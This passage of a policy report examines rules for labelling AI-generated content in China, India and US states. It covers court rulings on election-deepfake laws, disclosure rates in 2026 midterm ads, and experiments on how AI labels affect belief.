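The totals are small compared with what people upload. Qian compares the 960,000 items cleared in a two-month campaign with the more than 130 million videos uploaded daily across the Chinese internet. The campaign removed about 16,000 items a day, or one for every 8,000 videos. The campaign ran from April to June 2025, before the Measures took effect, and Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) describes a mixture of offences.

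Most of those 130 million videos are not AI-made, so AI output is a better comparison. Xinhua puts production in 2025 at more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips, or about 5.5 million a day. The two phases of the 2026 campaign removed about 11.6 million items between April and 2 September, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). That is between 75,000 and 93,000 a day, depending on when in April the campaign began. Even if every removed item was an AI clip, the daily removals were less than 2% of the previous year's daily output.

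A low removal rate would not matter if most AI content already carried a label, but nobody seems to have measured this on Chinese platforms with an upload test like those that auditors ran on Instagram and TikTok. The available evidence comes from individual observers. In February 2026, after an enforcement campaign, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a lifestyle app also called Xiaohongshu. Qian found many more there and on WeChat's video channels in early June, during the next campaign. These observations show that some AI videos go unlabelled despite the rule, but not what share.

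One cause is the fragile metadata, and another is the unreliable detection software that platforms fall back on. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but 55% on real images partly edited with AI. Users can also avoid labels easily. They can find watermark removers on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao, despite the ban on such tools, and some AI companies offer features that can remove the companies' own labels.

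Platforms differ in how much effort they put into policing AI content. Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake AI posts. Qian thinks this goes well beyond what the state demands and attributes it to Rednote's business, which depends on users feeling that they are talking to other people. A platform that earns money from traffic volume may have the opposite incentive.

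The standard specifies the height of a label's letters but not the share of AI content that a platform must detect. Qian argues that perfect detection is unattainable, and that regulators in practice tolerate some failure and use repeated campaigns to limit it. This reading of the record is plausible but hard to test, because the CAC has not published how much failure it accepts.

There is even less evidence on deception. The November announcement, reported in Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), described accounts that cloned celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and others that spread a false story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. Fourteen months after the Measures took effect, such fakes were still common enough to need a separate campaign. The rules may have reduced their number, but no published figures show whether they did.

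### Creators wrongly taken for machines

Detection software also wrongly flags human work as AI-made. Qian reports that many Rednote and Weibo users complain that platforms have flagged posts they wrote themselves, often because the posts followed a popular template. Digital artists have had so much work flagged as possibly AI-made that some livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. Nobody has counted these errors, but Rednote alone receives over 9 million posts a day. If its software wrongly flagged 1% of them, a hypothetical rate, more than 90,000 posts a day would carry a false notice.

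An artist can lose commissions because of a false notice. The Measures forbid improper labelling that harms other people's rights, but they give a wrongly flagged creator no procedure for appeal. Platforms that fear the regulator more than they fear their users have good reason to flag too much. Qian adds that wrong flags lead honest creators to seek evasion tools, which make detection less accurate for everyone.

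### Labels in the hands of the censor

The CAC also oversees the censorship of China's internet, and its AI campaigns enforce both censorship and labelling. During the one that produced the September totals, the authorities in Beijing told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). A platform that builds software to recognise cloned faces for the labelling rule can also use it to find forbidden satire. One account in the November announcement had made AI clips of public figures doing vulgar dances, and a label would not have protected it. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Measures have no lighter rule for satire.

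The six tags cover much more than AI content. Anyone who posts a video criticising a local hospital must first decide whether to tag it "personal opinion" or choose the no-label option, which is meant for records of real life. State television said the aim was to make every item's source traceable and its poster accountable. The regulator has so far publicised penalties for invented hardship stories, but it could use the same power against genuine footage that officials chose to call staged.

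Doubting a video can also be risky. In August the police publicised 14 cases of rumours about businesses. In one, a man in Yangzhou had claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-made. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that he had also invented an accident in which a self-driving vehicle hit a street cleaner, so his claim about the video was hardly an honest mistake. Such false claims do harm by discrediting genuine recordings, but viewers who fear punishment for a wrong guess will question fewer fake videos.

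Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required online services to verify the identity of people who post. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a similar requirement in 2012, but Chinese courts cannot strike down laws as unconstitutional. An "AI-generated" label therefore does little to reduce Chinese users' anonymity, because they already had almost none from the state.

The hidden marking could slightly reduce users' anonymity because, like California's markings, it carries a unique number that a provider might be able to trace to an account. Providers also keep a log of users who ask for files without a visible label. A screenshot defeats this kind of tracing, so the risk is greater for careless users than for determined ones. However, someone who strips a marking to hide from the police may be committing a further offence.

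### India's rules

India made labels compulsory through an amendment to its Information Technology Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. The rules resemble China's. Companies whose tools create realistic synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and display a label. The government dropped a draft requirement for labels to cover at least 10% of a picture, and it exempted routine editing. India enforces these duties mainly through liability, since a platform that knowingly neglects them can lose its legal protection for what users post. The amendment also cut the time for obeying official takedown orders from 36 hours to three, which leaves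 little time to check whether an order is lawful. India has no general real-name rule like China's, so its users have more anonymity to lose. Providers of AI tools must warn users that their identity can be disclosed to the victim if they create illegal synthetic content.

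## Disclaimers on AI election ads in the United States

American states that regulate AI in elections mostly put the duty on people who make or distribute the material, whereas China and India also put it on platforms. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in political messages by the end of 2025, and the number has probably risen since. Most of these laws require disclaimers, usually by making it unlawful to distribute a realistic fake of a candidate without a notice that the content is manipulated or AI-made. Texas and Minnesota ban such fakes during the periods their laws cover, even if they carry a notice.

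State laws cover different periods. Texas, which passed the first of these laws in 2019, covers the 30 days before an election. Minnesota covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the voting period before an election, according to FindLaw. California's 2024 law applied from 120 days before an election, and continued to apply to fakes of election officials and voting equipment for 60 days afterward. Florida's disclaimer rule applies at any time. A short period restricts speech only when voters have the least time to learn that a fake is false, but it leaves out earlier fakes that may still be circulating on polling day.

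No federal law requires a disclaimer when a political ad uses AI. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a special rule, saying only that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology the impostor uses. The same year, the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring on-air disclosure of AI in television and radio ads, but it has not adopted the rule. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* finds no consensus among state laws, which leaves campaigns with outdated rules written for other problems.

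### The Kamala Harris parody

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris on YouTube. An AI copy of her voice said she had been picked as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, and it carried a notice that its sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning the label or the notice, according to the court opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprints.

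California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the video and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers' page on the case, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). AB 2655 regulated platforms, while AB 2839 regulated speakers and took effect immediately.

AB 2839 covered audio and visual media intentionally created or altered so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. It prohibited distributing such content if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. The ban also covered fakes of election officials, voting machines and ballots that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the content could sue for an injunction or damages, even against a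 person who had only republished it.

Satire was legal only with a label reading "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", or the equivalent for images and audio. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text. In a 1920 × 1080 video whose largest caption is 135 pixels high, the label would need three lines at typical letter widths and would cover more than a third of the picture. If the caption were twice as high, the label would need six lines and would not fit on the screen. China's compulsory label is much smaller and can disappear after two seconds.

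On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, issued a preliminary injunction, which California did not appeal. The satirical news site The Babylon Bee and the online commentator Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case. On 29 August 2025 Mendez made the injunction permanent.

### Why the judge rejected the ban

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California first considered which speech AB 2839 targeted. The law applied only to speech about particular topics (candidates, officials and voting) and punished only fakes that could harm a candidate or weaken confidence in an election. It therefore prohibited an opponent's fake of a candidate insulting veterans, but not a supporter's fake of the same candidate rescuing a child from a flood. Judge Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which US courts treat as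 especially suspect.

The law also treated speakers differently. Candidates who posted fakes of themselves could escape liability by adding a disclaimer, as could broadcasters. Broadcasters and websites were also exempt from damages. Other speakers had neither protection. Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, and both sides agreed that it governed the ban.

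California argued that AB 2839 merely extended the First Amendment's existing exceptions for defamation and fraud. Mendez found that it went well beyond them. Defamation law compensates people whom a false statement has actually harmed, whereas AB 2839 applied if harm was reasonably likely, even to something as vague as a candidate's electoral prospects. Fraud requires that a victim relied on the lie or suffered an injury, and AB 2839 required neither. Mendez objected most strongly to letting almost any recipient sue, which would allow "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar".

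The judge accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest. The state's evidence included the cloned voice of President Biden in the New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024. But strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means, and he thought California had several less restrictive options. People harmed by a fake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The legislature could have limited the law to lies that actually intimidate or obstruct voters, or to checkable facts such as the date and place of voting. It could also have let only the injured candidate sue, or relied on fact-checking. As fact-checking tools, the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok.

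The judge also found the law too vague, giving the example of an AI video that shows a candidate calling for open borders. The video might win votes from the candidate's base and lose them elsewhere, so nobody could know in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate. California's lawyers had trouble applying the law. Early in the case, they said a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. They later argued that the plaintiffs' work was parody and not covered. At the final hearing, the judge asked whether the law applied to the Harris video, and they took no position.

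### The label and the joke

The part of the judgment on the satire label matters most for other disclosure laws. California compared the label to the notices of who paid for a political ad. Courts review those notices under exacting scrutiny, which is looser than strict scrutiny, and the notice the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* took up four seconds of a ten-second ad.

Mendez rejected the comparison. He reasoned that satire is creative work and that any forced addition to it imposes on the author's expression. He also held that a law compelling non-commercial speech faces strict scrutiny even if it requires only a factual statement. Because the label would often fill the screen, he wrote, it would "kill the joke" and drown out the message.

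His conclusion about this label is easier to defend than his general rule. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, applied the gentler test, exacting scrutiny, when it refused to block a San Francisco rule that requires political ads to name their funders' major donors. A different judge might therefore apply that test to a short, plain AI notice on an election ad. But a donor's name gives viewers information that isn't in the ad, while an AI notice on a parody explains the trick the parody depends on.

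California asked the judge to keep the satire label and delete only its size requirement. He refused because the law would then, oddly, have required labels from satirists and from candidates who published fakes of themselves, but not on malicious fakes. His reasoning leaves a little room for a law that requires the same modest notice on every realistic election fake, regardless of who makes it or whom it helps. Such a law would still have to pass whichever test the court chose.

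Unlike Ohio's rule in *McIntyre*, AB 2839 did not require speakers to put their names on their work, but lawsuits under it could still have exposed their identities. Kohls worked under a pseudonym, and any viewer could have sued the maker of a video like his and then asked the court to order the platform to identify the account holder.

### The case for the law

California's best argument was its expert's claim that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The expert also said that deepfakes stick in people's minds and can persuade them not to vote. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes and Grok already work at scale. Under strict scrutiny the state carries the burden of proof, and Mendez held that California had no substantial evidence that these alternatives would fail.

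The judge decided the point on that burden, and the underlying question remains open. A defamation suit can take years, and no court can rerun an election because a candidate later proves that a recording was fake. The judge's narrower alternative, a ban on lies about when and where to vote, would cover a false polling date but not a fabricated confession of bribery released the night before an election. Anyone who thinks such a fake could change a result has a reason to want a faster remedy than defamation law. But judges would have to apply that remedy before anyone had fully tested the evidence, so they would sometimes suppress true recordings and legitimate jokes.

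The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group focused on privacy, filed a brief supporting California that compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating government officials and against using someone's image or voice without permission. The analogy fits a deepfake well, since the harm comes from putting words in a real person's mouth. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws, and Mendez quoted the concession against the state. Impersonation laws generally concern people who pretend to be someone, whereas AB 2839 also covered people who shared a fake, as well as fakes of objects such as ballot boxes.

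Mendez's judgment bars California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. Other satirists would have to raise the same defence themselves, although any court would probably find his opinion persuasive. The judgment also does not bind the private recipients whom the law allows to sue.

### The platform law on appeal

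AB 2655 required large platforms to take down some deceptive election content, label other such content and let users report it. The judge permanently blocked it under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, he accepted in August 2025 that the act treated platforms as publishers of other people's content and replaced their judgement with the state's. The page by Kohls's lawyers is inconsistent about whether he ruled on AB 2655, but California's appeal would make little sense if he had not.

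California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and asked it in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. In the replies, filed in March, X relies on Section 230, while The Babylon Bee, the video site Rumble and Kohls also argue that the law violates the First Amendment. Eleven outside briefs support them, including Cohn (2026), which makes the Section 230 argument for the free-speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom. The case page listed no decision as of August 2026, and none seems to have followed. In the briefs, no one asks the court to revive AB 2839, so its defeat appears to be final.

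A Ninth Circuit ruling on Section 230 alone would not settle how far the First Amendment allows election disclaimers, because it would concern only platforms, but it could affect their other duties. California's requirement that large platforms display provenance data, which takes effect in January 2027, may face a similar challenge. The state could answer that displaying data already in a file differs from judging whether a post is deceptive.

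### Minnesota's ban survives for now

Minnesota's 2023 law is harsher than California's because it creates a crime. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a person commits the crime by sharing a deepfake during the period before an election or convention, knowing that it is one and intending to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video.

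Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law in January 2025. She also threw out a statement by one of the state's experts, the Stanford misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock, because it cited articles that an AI tool had invented.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld her refusal on 9 February without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The judges found that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not threaten him. He had labelled his video a parody, and they concluded that no reasonable viewer would take it for real. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

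Kohls asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that the statute makes no exception for such titles (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). The objection has some force, because although the ruling gives satirists an informal safe harbour, a prosecutor could still charge someone over a parody labelled in the wrong place. Under the ruling, the same video could also be lawful on Kohls's channel and criminal on the account of a politician who reposts it without the title.

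X has had no more success. In December 2025 Provinzino held that the company lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, but left its First Amendment claim open. In September 2026 Minnesota asked her to dismiss X's amended case, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution (per Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The law has therefore survived partly because the state has not enforced it, which makes it hard to challenge. Cautious speakers may still keep quiet because of it.

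### Montana's disclaimer for negative ads

Montana's 2025 law is closer to the usual state design, because it requires a disclaimer and doesn't ban ads that carry one. It still failed its first test in court. An independent political committee, Accountability in State Government, had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. In April 2026 three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who sent the committee letters with a deadline to respond. The committee sued on 6 May, about a week after the first letter, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* on AI Challenge Watch, a website that tracks such cases.

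The commissioner said that he would dismiss the complaints, but the court held that this did not end the dispute. On 16 September it found the law probably unconstitutional. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the law required disclaimers only on negative ads, so the judge saw the same viewpoint discrimination that Mendez had found in California. The injunction again protects only the plaintiffs. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) reports that it covers the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, for this election.

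The flyers are a fair example of the deception these laws are meant to address, since a voter could easily believe that a candidate had posed with the flag. A legislature could cover them by dropping the condition that an ad be negative and requiring the same notice on flattering fakes. This would remove the viewpoint problem but burden more speakers.

| Law | What it requires | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
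| California AB 2839 | No harmful election fakes; satire only with a label | Struck down in August 2025, for the named plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms must remove or label fakes | Blocked in August 2025 under Section 230; on appeal |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | No deepfakes meant to harm a candidate or sway an election | In force; no ruling on free speech |
| Montana's 2025 law | A disclaimer on negative ads with AI content | Blocked in September 2026, for the plaintiffs only |

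No court seems to have upheld an election-deepfake law after fully considering its effect on speech.

### What the midterm ads disclosed

The 2026 midterms were the first national elections held when many states had AI disclosure laws and video generators were cheap. The best figures on disclosure come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By May it had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. The 69% of ads that carried no AI disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending. Fortune reported that the project had found about 220 ads by 11 October, over 70% of which did not disclose their use of AI.

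Campaigns spent more on ads without disclaimers than on ads with them. In the September figures, about 113 ads had no disclaimer and 51 had one. Average spending was roughly $550,000 per ad without a disclaimer and $350,000 per ad with one.

The 70% is not a violation rate, because many of the ads broke no law. At the last full count, more than a third of states had no disclaimer law for AI election ads. The existing laws often covered only realistic fakes of real people, so an AI-made crowd or factory needed no disclaimer. Some ads ran before the pre-election period their state's law covered, and others could claim an exception for satire. How far states may regulate ads in congressional races is also unsettled, because federal campaign law overrides state law on many points. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would have to sort the ads by state, date, office and content, then count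 disclaimers only where the law required one.

Wesleyan's way of finding ads may also make disclosure look more common than it was. The researchers followed news reports, watched for AI visuals in their own tracking, and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer. Ads that disclose AI are easy to find by searching, but the others are counted only if someone notices them. If, to use invented numbers, campaigns ran 400 AI ads and 60 had a disclaimer, the search might find 50 of those 60 while reporters and staff spotted 110 of the other 340. The count would then show that 31% of ads disclosed AI (50 of 160), when the true share was 15%. News coverage could have the opposite effect, because an undisclosed deepfake makes a better story than a labelled one. But the count also misses the most convincing fakes, which nobody recognises, and nearly all of those would be undisclosed.

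Disclosure did not rise as election day approached and the state laws' windows opened, as it should have if those laws drove it. If "over 70%" means at least 154 of 220 ads, then at least 41 of the roughly 56 ads added after 4 September, about three in four, had no disclaimer. The longer windows had already opened by that date, 60 days before the vote. This is only rough evidence, since an ad found in October may have first run in the summer.

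A direct test of state disclosure laws would compare how often AI election ads carry disclaimers in states that require them and in states that do not, but no one seems to have published that comparison. Wesleyan's release gives only national totals. The Associated Press correctly reported that state laws had not ended the lack of disclosure (Goldin, 2026, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*), but this does not show how much worse it would have been without them. Experiments address the separate question of how much a disclaimer changes what voters believe.

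Four in five of the ads in the September count came from Republican candidates or pro-Republican groups, and 11% came from pro-Democratic sponsors. Any enforcement in 2026 would therefore have fallen mostly on Republicans, and their opponents were the people most likely to file complaints.

### Bruce Blakeman's ads in New York

In the New York governor's race, a campaign skipped a disclosure that the state requires. Federal law is not at issue because this is a state election. New York requires the disclosure on political communications that use "materially deceptive media", with an exception for parody and satire. As enacted in 2024, the law lets a candidate shown in such media seek an injunction.

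Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee, ran against the Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul. The newspaper Newsday found at least 17 videos that appeared to contain AI content among his posts from 1 January to 17 July. They showed Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as *South Park* characters, thieves, furniture movers and basketball players. ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026) reported that in July Blakeman called the ads humorous and a spokesman for Hochul called them "straight up lying".

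On 10 August, state Democratic Party chair Jay Jacobs filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections, accusing Blakeman of breaking the disclosure law and of paying for the ads partly with public matching funds. Hughes (2026), in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, found that many of the videos had a disclosure at the end and some had none. Blakeman's campaign had earlier called the videos clear examples of satire. The board declined to comment.

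Three weeks later Blakeman released a mock prescription drug commercial, which Cole (2026) described on 2 September in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*. In the 43-second video, realistic versions of Mamdani and Hochul stroll through a park and introduce themselves, and a voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". Small text stating that Blakeman's campaign paid for the video stays on screen throughout but never mentions AI, according to Goldin.

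The campaign's satire defence is plausible for this ad and stronger for the *South Park* one, which no viewer would take for a recording. It is weaker as a general excuse, because Blakeman had put disclosures on many of the other videos and so can hardly argue that a notice always ruins the joke. But a notice at the end may not satisfy the law, because the 2024 text requires it to stay on screen for the whole video, in type as large as the largest other text. Judge Mendez objected to much the same format in California. New York's law is easier to defend because it exempts satire completely, but the exemption also gives the maker of any attack ad with a joke in it an argument for leaving the notice out.

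The board had 85 days between the complaint and the election on 3 November, but it seems to have published no finding on the AI ads in that time or since. Hochul does not appear to have asked a court for an injunction either. In October the Democrats asked the board to withhold further matching funds from Blakeman, but *NY Democrats ask board to halt Blakeman campaign matching funds* (2026) reports that this request concerned his contribution claims, and that officials had not found improper payments or suspended any money.

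No fine or conviction under any state's election-deepfake law seems to have become public by early December 2026. The penalties for the New Hampshire robocall were based on other laws. In Montana, a regulator opened an investigation, but the committee sued and won an injunction before paying anything.

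## Experiments on what labels do to viewers and readers

Even a correctly displayed disclaimer on a campaign ad reduces deception only if viewers notice it and then believe the ad's false parts less. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to see the same post, message or video with or without a label, so a sizeable difference between the two groups' answers probably comes from the label.

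### Misleading pictures

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two survey experiments on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that fact-checkers had called misleading, such as Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York. Some of the posts had a small banner under the picture. Participants then answered unrelated questions, meant to take their minds off the banner, before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

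In the first experiment, a banner reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.24). This small drop would move someone of average belief to about the 44th percentile.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly on politics, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. Six posts used AI-made or AI-altered pictures and six used genuine photographs from news outlets. A label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations (interval 0.13 to 0.42).

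Neither experiment included true claims illustrated with AI pictures, so neither could show whether labels help people separate true claims from false ones or just make them more doubtful. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Participants answered yes or no to the central claim of each of 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI-made or human-made picture.

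Participants correctly rejected false claims shown with an AI picture 84.9% of the time if the picture had an "AI-Generated" label and 82.1% if it did not. The label therefore prevented roughly one in six of the mistakes people would otherwise have made. Participants already knew that their task was to spot false claims, which probably made the label's effect smaller than it would have been in an ordinary feed.

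### What the label says

Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which tell viewers how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. Early research favoured process-based labels. Epstein and colleagues found in 2023 that the term "AI-generated" had fairly neutral associations in the United States, Mexico and Brazil, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues.

Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels with stronger wording lowered belief more. In their first experiment, "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". "False" lowered it by 0.23, though its difference from "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In their second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

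The wording mattered more for what people said they would do. The "AI-Generated" banner had no detectable effect on whether participants would share, like or comment on a post, while the other three labels in the first experiment made them less willing to share or like it. A process label may therefore do little to slow the spread of a fake, even if viewers believe the fake less.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading". But the small print under the "Misleading" label also said that AI had generated the media, so both labels told viewers that AI had been used. The researchers suggest that viewers treat any label as a general caution and pay little attention to its exact meaning.

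Harm-based labels are also harder to defend legally. A picture's origin is a fact, and US courts are fairly lenient about compulsory factual notices in commerce. But someone has to judge whether a picture is misleading, and a speaker who disagrees can object to carrying the state's opinion. The EU's AI Act requires only disclosure of AI origin, a label that is easier to defend but probably has less effect on viewers.

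### Arguments written by AI

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, reports mixed findings on labels for text. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI, rather than a human, as the author. In another, disclosure made little difference when the messages suited the reader's personality.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in favour of it. They chose policies on which few people have firm views, such as paying college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

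The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, with an interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers, however, moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

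Nearly 95% of readers who saw the AI label believed it, whereas only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The label corrected readers' mistakes about authorship without making the message less persuasive. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and a reader persuaded by a sound argument has no obvious reason to change her mind on learning who wrote it. But much mass-produced AI propaganda needs no false statements, and this result suggests that labels may not make it less persuasive.

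### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that a deepfake confession still influenced many people who knew it was fake, even though a recording of something that never happened is no evidence and should be easy to disregard.

Their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a one-minute video of an invented local official, John Carter, who appears to admit taking a bribe while someone secretly films him in a bar. One version was a genuine recording of an actor, and another was a deepfake in which software had swapped in a different actor's face. Before the video, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which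 slot machine noise hid the incriminating words.

The second experiment shows the effect of each warning most fully. The table gives the share of participants who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

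In the control group, the share was 10.4%. Relative to that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. The groups had only 34 to 48 people, so the true value of the 47.1% figure could plausibly be between 30% and 64%. A third experiment, with 223 British participants, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. A specific warning cut the share from 87.5% to 56%.

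Some participants may not have believed the warning. But in the first experiment, 52 of the people who saw it agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of them still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. More of the 52 said they judged the video fake because of something they noticed in it, such as a visual flaw, than because of the warning. Looking for such signs will help people less as fakes improve.

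The main weakness of these experiments is their invented setting. Carter is a fictional character, so participants may have judged Carter guilty within the story despite the warning, just as people watching a crime film consider the villain guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. The experiments probably overstate how many voters would believe a flagged confession by a real senator they already know a good deal about.

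Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false" lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still gave much higher ratings than people who had read only the briefing.

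The researchers then tried discrediting the witness as well, with a voiceover describing her as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the effect the video had with a respectable-seeming witness and no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers learn from the warning that the accusation is fake, but not who was driving, so they fill the gap with the only name they have. If they are right, a label would work better alongside an account of what really happened.

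Similar results have appeared in research on subjects other than invented crimes. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

Warnings also make people doubt genuine recordings. Wrongly flagging the real confession as a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from about 90% to 66% (see table). The general reminder did not make people more likely to call either video a fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt in both cases. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which seem to create doubt without directing it at any particular video.

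### True posts with labels and false posts without them

Viewers often take "made by AI" to mean "untrue". *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that people doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop in perceived accuracy in a random sample of British adults, which is better evidence about the public than the volunteer panels most of these studies use.

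Labels on pictures had a similar effect in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, making participants less likely to believe true claims that came with AI pictures. Overall, participants in the groups with labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who saw no labels. They scored an average of 0.41, against 0.47, on a standard measure of discrimination where zero means guessing. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, so the safest reading is that labels did not improve people's judgement overall. To get enough true claims with AI pictures, the researchers rewrote the captions of fakes, and some of the pictures and captions may have looked odd together.

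The implied authenticity effect is a rise in people's trust in unlabelled posts when other posts carry labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it by labelling only three of the six AI pictures that each participant in the label groups saw. People in those groups rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher on the authenticity scale (interval 0.006 to 0.031) than people who saw no labels. This was about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. The rise was clear for genuine photographs, at 0.024. For unlabelled AI pictures it was 0.011, which could be chance, so the experiment did not establish that labelling some AI pictures makes people trust the unlabelled ones more.

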